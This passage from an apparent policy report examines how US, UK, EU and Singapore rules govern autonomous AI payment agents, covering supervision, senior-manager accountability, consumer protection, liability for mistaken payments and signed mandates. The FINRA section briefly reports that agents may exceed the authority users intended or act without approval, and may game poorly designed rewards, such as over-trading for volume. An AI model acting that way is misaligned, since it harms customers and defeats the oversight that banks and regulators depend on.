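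The legal status of guidance has been disputed before. According to American Banker's article, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to submit rules to Congress, but falling under it does not make a document enforceable against a bank. The article therefore goes too far when it infers that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory force. Still, bankers treated SR 11-7 as the standard for 15 years.

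Recent OCC policies may weaken supervisory pressure on banks. The agency has changed how it handles enforcement and matters requiring attention to concentrate on problems that materially affect safety, soundness and legal compliance. Large banks may still face enforcement for practices that would not bring a similar response at a community bank, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. In October, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap policies that set a higher threshold for criticising banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

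Focusing on material problems is reasonable, but it works poorly for agents if examiners wait for losses before they act. An agent with a $50 million ceiling and no tested kill switch may have a perfect record until its first serious failure. Examiners should judge materiality by what the agent could lose, as the OCC's principle suggests.

### State examiners and brokers

The OCC framework does not cover every bank. States supervise about 79% of US banks by number, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), and their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers in September. Many of the largest banks have national charters, but BNY's main bank has a New York charter, so one of the most advanced users of agents answers mainly to state examiners and the Federal Reserve. Because the OCC and the states have each published their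 own risk tiers, two banks using the same supplier agent may get different questions about it.

Brokers have had more specific advice for longer. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, discussed agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025. It warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, or take so many steps that nobody can reconstruct a decision. They may also mishandle sensitive data or lack specialist knowledge. FINRA also warned about badly designed rewards. For instance, an agent rewarded for trading volume might trade far more than a client needs.

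FINRA suggested that brokers consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to require a person's approval, how to track its decisions and how to restrict its actions. These suggestions created no new obligations, but FINRA's rules already require brokers to supervise their business, whatever technology they use. An agent that sends orders to an exchange also comes under the Market Access Rule, which requires hard limits before the orders go out. A bank that follows the April guidance and answers every question in the OCC's framework might have no comparable limit on an agent's payments.

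### Freedom to experiment, or exposure to later criticism

The American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance as making room for responsible innovation, according to American Banker's article. The article itself argues that rigidly applying SR 11-7 to language models had created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. On this view, a bank can now design tests that suit an agent instead of spending months trying to validate it with a form meant for credit models. The bank can also change those tests as it learns more, without waiting for regulators to revise a standard.

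The same article warns that examiners will still ask how a bank monitors its agents and who challenges them. The bank must choose its own answer and may find out only after a loss that the examiner considers it inadequate. In Banking Dive, a partner at the law firm Duane Morris said of earlier OCC changes for community banks that examiners' discretion can "cut both ways". He doubted that experienced examiners would suddenly change their outlook and thought discretion could lead to inconsistent treatment.

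This uncertainty could encourage banks to experiment with agents that draft and propose while discouraging highly autonomous ones. Suppose that letting an agent make payments alone would save a bank $2 million a year, and that an adverse finding would cost $30 million in repairs and delays. The bank should go ahead only if the yearly chance of such a finding is below about 7%. A clear standard would let the bank estimate that chance and reduce it by complying. Without one, a cautious bank will probably keep the human reviewer, since it already gets most of the savings at T2 and can show that a person approved each payment.

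There is little evidence on what banks have done. In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), most of whose members are financial institutions with more than $10 billion in assets, told the White House's science office that a lack of regulatory clarity could create barriers to AI. It said this six months before the exclusion, while SR 11-7 was still in force, so the statement cannot show whether removing SR 11-7 helped. Trade groups also have an interest in lighter rules.

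Since April, no large US bank has publicly described a broad move to T3 or T4 for payments. If the old guidance had been the main obstacle, some banks should have started to move, though seven months is a short time to redesign a payment process. The Hugging Face break-in also gave banks a separate reason for caution, which makes the period hard to interpret.

Examiners' questions seem to have mattered more than the text of the guidance. By June, regulators had begun asking these questions in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar with the matter who described a further increase in scrutiny in October. Schroeder reports that US regulators have been asking what limits banks place on advanced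 models and how they monitor them. Banks tightened their controls during the same months, even though there was no binding standard for agents. This fits fear of later criticism better than a new sense of freedom, but the escapes alone could also explain it.

DBS in Singapore and the large British banks also keep a person in charge of most consequential actions, though they answer to different regulators. The gap in US supervision is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for banks' caution, and filling it might not change much until the controls improve. A better test would compare national banks with state-chartered banks of similar size over the next two years. If the OCC's framework gives banks useful clarity, the national banks should let their agents make more small payments without approval than the state-chartered banks do.

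## Who answers for an agent's actions

US supervisors have left banks to decide how to control agents, but other laws already largely determine who pays when an agent causes a loss. The law does not treat an AI agent as a person, so nobody can sue, fine or ban it, and the losses it causes fall on the bank, the bank's customer or the agent's supplier. Most of these laws allow highly autonomous agents and make someone responsible for the results.

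### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Each senior manager at a UK bank has a Statement of Responsibilities, a document that lists what they are accountable for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can fine or ban the manager, but only if it shows that the manager did not take the "reasonable steps" that someone in that job should have taken to prevent the breach.

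In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Five years later, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not made sure TSB properly checked whether the supplier that built and ran the system was ready. The case did not involve AI, but a manager who accepts a vendor's word that an agent is safe could face much the same criticism.

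The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told Reuters in December 2025 that the regime would apply to agents. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November, with expectations for banks, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers even if someone else supplied the system. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls would manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations". A manager who only reads weekly reports on past payments would struggle to meet that expectation.

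*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, found that the regime comes under more strain as autonomy rises. It uses a five-level scale based on the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver authorises what the AI has prepared, which is roughly T2. An observer watches an agent that acts within set limits, which is closer to T3 or T4. The review found that the regime works well at the first three levels and that oversight gets harder when the human is an approver. When the human is an observer, accountability is still formally clear, but the manager may struggle to prove that anyone had meaningful control.

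Mills does not propose replacing the regime, and none of the firms that responded to the review wanted a different model of accountability. But Mills thinks full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well with the current regulatory framework".

### Reasonable steps when nobody reviews the action

The FCA considers it reasonable to hold managers accountable for AI they do not fully understand. Some in the industry argue that this is unduly burdensome, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the SMCR never required senior managers to do everything themselves. For example, a bank's head of payments does not personally approve every payment.

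That is a good answer to the claim that managers must review each action, but it doesn't make an agent equivalent to a member of staff. A manager can ask a clerk why a payment looked right and usually get a useful answer. The clerk also works slowly enough for a colleague to notice a run of mistakes, and a vendor cannot replace the clerk overnight with someone who behaves differently. Reasonable steps for an agent must therefore include some that a manager would not need for staff.

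Suppose two British banks run the same payment agent at T4 with a ceiling of £400,000 a day, and each loses £300,000 in one morning to forged invoices. At the first bank, the manager chose the ceiling because the board had agreed to bear a loss of that size. Independent testers had tried to get past the ceiling, staff had rehearsed the kill switch, and the bank had repeated the tests after the vendor's last update. At the second bank, the manager copied the ceiling from the vendor's brochure, and nobody followed up on two alerts raised the week before the loss. The FCA would have a much stronger case against the second manager, even though both banks lost the same amount.

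On this view, the manager exercises judgement over the operating boundary, the tests and the response to warnings, rather than over each payment. The manager also needs to record those decisions and the reasons for them, partly because an agent may still be in use after the person who approved it has left. A successor would struggle to defend the £400,000 ceiling without knowing why it was set. According to the FCA, changes to the regime that took effect on 24 April 2026 allow a new senior manager to act in the role while the regulator considers the application, and the conduct rules apply from the start.

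What counts as reasonable depends partly on what competent people in the same job normally do, but hardly any bank has a T4 payment agent to compare with. The first manager to approve one takes a personal risk that later managers will not. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA in early 2026 to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers.

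The FCA responded with *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices published on 19 October. It covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complains that it does little to clarify what the regulator expects. Lawyers expect enforcement to follow, because the FCA has found failings in how more than 200 firms use AI, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

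UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, warned against premature additional regulation or guidance and said any that came should target specific points of uncertainty. What counts as reasonable steps for a T4 agent is one such point. The FCA could address it without a new rule by publishing two or three worked examples of such agents, with the ceilings, tests and reports it would consider adequate.

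### The Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty is a set of FCA rules that require firms to work towards good results for ordinary customers, as Mills explains. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, support customers in pursuing their financial objectives, and offer fair value. They must also communicate in a way that lets people make informed decisions, and provide proper support afterwards. For payment services, the Duty protects consumers and very small businesses, so it would probably not cover a manufacturer with several hundred suppliers.

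It would cover a bank's agent that moves a customer's spare cash into better savings accounts. Suppose the agent finds an account that pays one percentage point more but requires 90 days' notice, and moves £3,000 into it. The customer gains £30 a year. Then the boiler breaks, and the customer has to borrow £3,000 for three months at 25% annual interest, which costs about £190. The agent followed its instructions, but the harm was foreseeable. A bank could prevent it by having software keep a minimum balance that the customer can withdraw without notice.

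Mills warns that a single consent may not be enough for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions, and that customers may lose money before they notice. Asking them to approve every decision would remove the benefit of having an agent. A bank could instead ask for consent again when there is an important change, such as a new type of product, and send a monthly summary with an easy way to undo recent transfers. These steps would be good evidence that a customer had the chance to object, but weaker evidence that they understood.

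According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA's guidance for consumers describes people either approving each transaction or letting an agent act within limits they set in advance. The FCA therefore does not object to advance consent in itself. It also encourages consumers to check what protection they would have if a transaction went wrong.

Who answers for an agent's actions depends heavily on who supplies the agent. The FCA has warned that agents could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity", according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). A bank's savings agent is covered by the Consumer Duty, but a general chatbot that gives similar suggestions may not be. About 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, and Mills found that few realise they might have no formal route to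 compensation.

A company can't avoid regulation just by calling itself a technology company. Albu reports that it may need the FCA's authorisation for activities such as payment services, credit broking and financial advice. A company whose app compares savings accounts could later need authorisation if an update lets the app move the money.

### European limits on automated decisions

The EU's rules are more specific than Britain's, but they apply to particular uses of AI rather than to autonomy in general. The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life or health insurance as "high-risk". It excludes fraud detection from this category and does not list paying suppliers.

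Article 14 of the Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. A bank that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Act does not require a person to approve each loan. One trained employee who monitors an agent's lending decisions, checks a sample and can halt the agent might be enough, although nobody knows how many decisions per employee a regulator would accept. If the agent makes 5,000 decisions a day, an employee who can properly check 50 sees 1% of them.

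These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. A bank that deploys a lending agent today has about a year before the duties apply.

The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes a stricter limit. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person contest the decision, give their side and have a human intervene.

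In December 2023, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company, and the court rejected an argument banks had used, that the only decision was the one the lender made later. A process may therefore fall under Article 22 even if a human signs off at the end. If loan officers followed an agent's recommendation 998 times out of 1,000, a court might well find that the agent had made the decisions. Hsu and colleagues would similarly reclassify a T2 agent whose reviewer approves everything.

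Article 22 protects individuals, so it has little to do with one company paying another. But some suppliers are self-employed. If the manufacturer's supplier agent stopped paying a self-employed designer over suspected fraud, the designer could argue that this was a significant automated decision about an individual. Holding the payment for a few days until a person reviews it would carry much less legal risk than refusing it permanently.

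Britain inherited Article 22 but has loosened it. Since February 2026, UK law has allowed most significant automated decisions as long as the firm tells people about them and offers human review and a chance to object. It keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The European Commission has also proposed relaxing Article 22 slightly, by clarifying that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

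The third EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. It makes a bank's board ultimately responsible for its technology risks. The bank has to test its systems, keep a register of its technology suppliers, and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function. It must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

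DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. An intruder taking over the supplier agent clearly meets this definition, but the agent misreading an email and paying the wrong company may not, if every system worked as designed. A supervisor that relied on incident reports could therefore miss the mistakes that are new with agents.

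DORA also lets EU authorities directly oversee technology suppliers that are critical to finance. The first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, has 19 companies. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

| EU law | Forbids | Permits | Leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | High-risk systems that people cannot oversee or stop | Lending decisions with no approval of each one | How many decisions one person can effectively oversee |
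| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects on a person, unless an exception applies | Such decisions with a contract or explicit consent, plus human review on request | How much a reviewer must do for a decision to count as human |
| DORA | Running critical technology without testing, supplier controls and an exit plan | Any level of autonomy | Whether an agent's bad judgement counts as an incident |

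### When an agent pays the wrong party

Suppose a homeowner gives a personal AI agent the login to their bank account and tells it to pay a roofer $2,000. The agent finds a company with a similar name and pays it instead. The company has spent the money and won't return it.

In the United States, Regulation E limits a consumer's loss from an "unauthorized" electronic transfer to $50 if they report it within two business days of learning that their card, code or other means of access was lost or stolen. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The homeowner seems to qualify, because they never authorized a payment to this company.

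But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave the means of access to, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The official commentary adds that the customer is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority. So the homeowner would probably lose the whole $2,000. The commentary's examples are a relative and a co-worker, so how the exclusion applies to software is unsettled. Treating the agent as a tool would not help, because the homeowner would then count as having started the transfer personally.

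Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears at most £35 of the loss from a stolen login. The homeowner can argue that they consented to paying only the roofer.

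The bank has good grounds to argue that anyone using the correct login gives consent in the agreed way. It also has good grounds to argue that the homeowner broke the duty to keep the login safe, either deliberately or through gross negligence, which removes the £35 limit. If the agent entered the wrong account number, the bank has carried out the payment correctly in law and only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. EU law is similar, with a €50 limit.

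The result also depends on how the payment went wrong:

| What happened | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| The agent confused two companies | The homeowner probably bears the loss | Disputed, for the reasons above |
| A criminal stole the login from the agent's developer | Unauthorised; at most $50 if reported promptly, even if the homeowner was careless | Unauthorised; at most £35, unless the bank proves gross negligence or a deliberate breach |
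| A forged invoice deceived the agent | The homeowner probably bears the loss | A refund is possible, but the wording of the fraud rules is a problem |
| The homeowner had already told the bank to cut the agent off | The bank bears the loss | The bank bears the loss, unless the homeowner acted fraudulently |

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of payment scams, up to £85,000 each, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The wording of the rules matters in the third row because they define a scam as one in which a criminal deceives "a consumer" into making the payment. If only the agent read the forged invoice, a bank could argue that nobody deceived the consumer. That would be strange, because the homeowner would get less protection for delegating the task than for making the same mistake in person.

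When a user agrees only a budget in advance, it is harder to tell which payments are unauthorised. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month without approving any particular payment. A court could treat every payment within the budget as part of an agreed series. That would make the law predictable, but the user would bear the cost of every foolish purchase the agent made within the budget.

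AI agents may weaken the extra protection British consumers get when they pay by credit card. Under Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, a buyer can claim against the card company if a purchase costing more than £100 and up to £30,000 goes wrong. The consumer group Which? warns that this right depends on a direct chain between the customer, the card company and the seller, and that a card company may say an AI shopping agent has broken it.

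The manufacturer has less protection than the homeowner because Regulation E covers only household accounts. A company's wire transfers in the US fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted. An agent with valid credentials will pass the bank's security procedure. If the company and its bank agreed on that procedure, it was commercially reasonable, and the bank followed it in good faith, the company usually has to accept the payment, even if it never authorised it.

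The starting point may be different if the bank supplies the agent, because the manufacturer can then say that the mistaken instruction came from the bank's software. The contract would probably decide the matter, so the manufacturer should check who bears a loss before it looks at the price. Suing the developer is unlikely to help much. New EU product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses such as a payment to the wrong company.

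### Regulators' questions and banks' blocks

Albu reports that the FCA wants firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. Firms should also work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA did not say who should bear any resulting loss.

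Deciding who answers for an agent's actions may require new rules. In March, the FCA said it would consider whether regulation must change to support payments by agents, which Payment Expert (2026) describes as a notable step beyond its usual position that existing rules are enough. The FCA is working on this with the Treasury, according to Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*. Other regulators will also be involved. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) points out that one shopping agent could concern the UK's data protection, financial, online safety and competition regulators at once.

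US banks have kept third-party agents out of customers' accounts, Reuters reported. The legal position helps explain why. To a bank, an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks the same as the customer or a thief. If the bank lets the agent in, it may have to investigate, and perhaps refund, any payment the customer later disputes. Mills argues that a firm that cannot clearly allocate liability for a third-party agent's mistakes will rationally ask the customer to confirm every step.

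Banks also have a commercial reason to block agents. Mills estimates that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts in the UK. If agents moved all of it to accounts that paid two percentage points more, savers would gain £6 billion a year, mostly at the expense of banks. This doesn't cast doubt on the security problem, but a regulator should be wary if banks keep blocking agents after it is solved.

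Singapore's regulator agrees with the banks for now. On 19 November, Chia Der Jiun, managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), warned consumers not to give AI agents the login details for their financial accounts, saying there were not enough safeguards to ensure that agents act safely and follow instructions (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). A bank can't tell whether the customer controls the agent or whether the agent is following its instructions, and nobody has settled who is responsible if it departs from them.

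A shared login is a poor way to delegate, even to a reliable agent. A homeowner who shares their login so that an agent can make one payment also lets it do everything else they can do in the account, and they have to change the password to stop it.

In the next phase of its work on runtime checks, MAS plans to replace shared logins with a "know your agent" protocol. The name recalls the "know your customer" checks that banks make before opening an account. Goh reports that a bank using the protocol will learn who the agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it comes from, and how reliable it is. The bank can then decide what to let the agent do and give it its own secure channel.

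For the roofer's bill, the bank might learn that the agent comes from a known developer, acts for the homeowner, and may make one payment of up to $2,000 to one named account this week. The payment to the similar-sounding company would then fail because its account is not the one in the mandate. Reliability will be the hardest field to fill, since developers have an incentive to overstate it and no accepted test exists. An independently verified Agent Reliability Profile could help if it works.

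The protocol will not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake within its mandate. MAS's two planned trials should provide some evidence on that. In one, companies will set mandates for agents that manage their cash, and banks will decide the terms on which they accept each instruction. In the other, banks and payment firms will check a customer agent's identity and authority before carrying out its payments.

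Britain has no equivalent. Mills notes that the country has no definition of an agent's identity and no register of the companies that operate agents, so a bank cannot distinguish a genuine agent from an impostor. Open banking lets licensed apps connect to an account without the customer's password, but Mills says its consent model requires a person to click "approve". One useful exception already exists, the "variable recurring payment", in which a customer approves limits once and the app can then make payments within them. Britain's largest banks have had to support these since 2022 for transfers between a customer's own accounts. Such transfers would suit the savings agent well, because money moved by mistake would still belong to the customer.

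### What a signed mandate proves

Several technology and payment companies are building their own ways to record an agent's authority. Google announced one of the best known, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. Its central idea is the mandate, a digital document, cryptographically signed by the customer, that sets out what an agent may buy.

Suppose the homeowner wants garden lights and will not be available when they come into stock. In Google's original design, the purchase would go roughly like this:

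1. The homeowner signs an "intent mandate" that lets the agent buy one set of lights for up to £120 before Friday.
2. The agent finds a set for £95, and the shop signs a "cart mandate" that fixes the item and the price.
3. The agent completes the purchase under the intent mandate. If the homeowner had been present, they would have signed the cart themselves.
4. A "payment mandate" tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and that the customer was not present.

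The homeowner's device holds a secret key, which it uses to compute a signature from the exact text of the mandate. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has changed £120 to £1,200. A bank can therefore establish much more about a disputed purchase than it could from a shared login, such as whether a £150 purchase exceeded the signed £120 limit.

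But the signature proves only that someone with the key approved that text, not that the homeowner understood it or was the person holding the phone. The shop may be fraudulent and never send the lights. If the mandate said only "one set of lights", the agent may also have bought indoor lights that the homeowner didn't want. A narrower mandate reduces this risk, but writing one for every purchase takes almost as long as shopping.

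A mandate can also fail to cap total spending. If the agent shows the same £120 mandate to two shops at once, each may find it valid, and the total could reach £240. Somebody has to keep a running total and a list of cancelled mandates, and every seller or bank has to check both before accepting a payment. The same problem arises when twenty simultaneous payments reach a runtime check, but it is harder to solve here because no single bank sees every purchase.

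The legal effect of a signed mandate is uncertain too. In Britain, consent has to take a form that the customer and the bank have agreed, so a mandate counts as consent only if the bank's terms recognise it. In the United States, a signed limit of $120 would be excellent evidence that the agent had no authority to spend $150. But if a court decided that the customer had given the agent the means of access, the customer could still be liable for the full amount. Lawmakers could fix this by defining payments outside a signed mandate as unauthorised, which would give the bank a strong reason to block them.

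Agents can operate at a large scale before anyone settles who answers for their actions. Mills cites a figure of 120 million agent-initiated transactions in one week of February 2026 on the Chinese payment service Alipay. Customers may have confirmed some of these payments, but the figure does not show how many.

### Rules that bar autonomy and rules that make it costly

Very few of these rules would stop a bank from running the manufacturer's supplier agent at T4. Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to a ban on autonomy, but it concerns serious decisions about individuals and has exceptions. The AI Act will rule out a lending agent that nobody can oversee or stop. Licensing rules keep unauthorised companies from offering regulated services, whether through an agent or a person. If a bank says the law prevents it from automating supplier payments, the reason is therefore probably its own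 caution.

The other rules add costs, which vary greatly with the size of the payments. Suppose a bank promised to refund every mistake its agent made. If the agent made a million payments a month averaging £50 and one in 5,000 was wrong, the bank would refund £10,000 a month. Handling the 200 complaints at £100 each would bring the total to £30,000, or 3p per payment. If the payments averaged £50,000, the refunds alone would come to £10 million, or £10 per payment, which is probably more than the cost of having someone check each one.

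For small payments, strict liability might encourage autonomy more than the present uncertainty does. The bank could add 3p to its price, and customers would know they were safe. It cannot price a dispute in the same way when nobody knows how a court would decide it. A clear rule making customers bear the loss would also be cheap for the bank, but it would give customers good reason not to use the agent and the bank less reason to make it reliable.

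A bank can't simply absorb the cost of a manager's personal liability. The FCA's rules stop a firm from paying a manager's fine, and insurance can't cover it either. If removing a reviewer saves the bank £2 million a year, the manager who approves the change gets little of that money but could lose their career if it goes badly. The manager may therefore reasonably refuse an agent that would be good for the bank and its customers. Clearer guidance on reasonable steps would reduce that problem. The threat of a fine would remain, giving the manager a reason to check whether the ceiling works.
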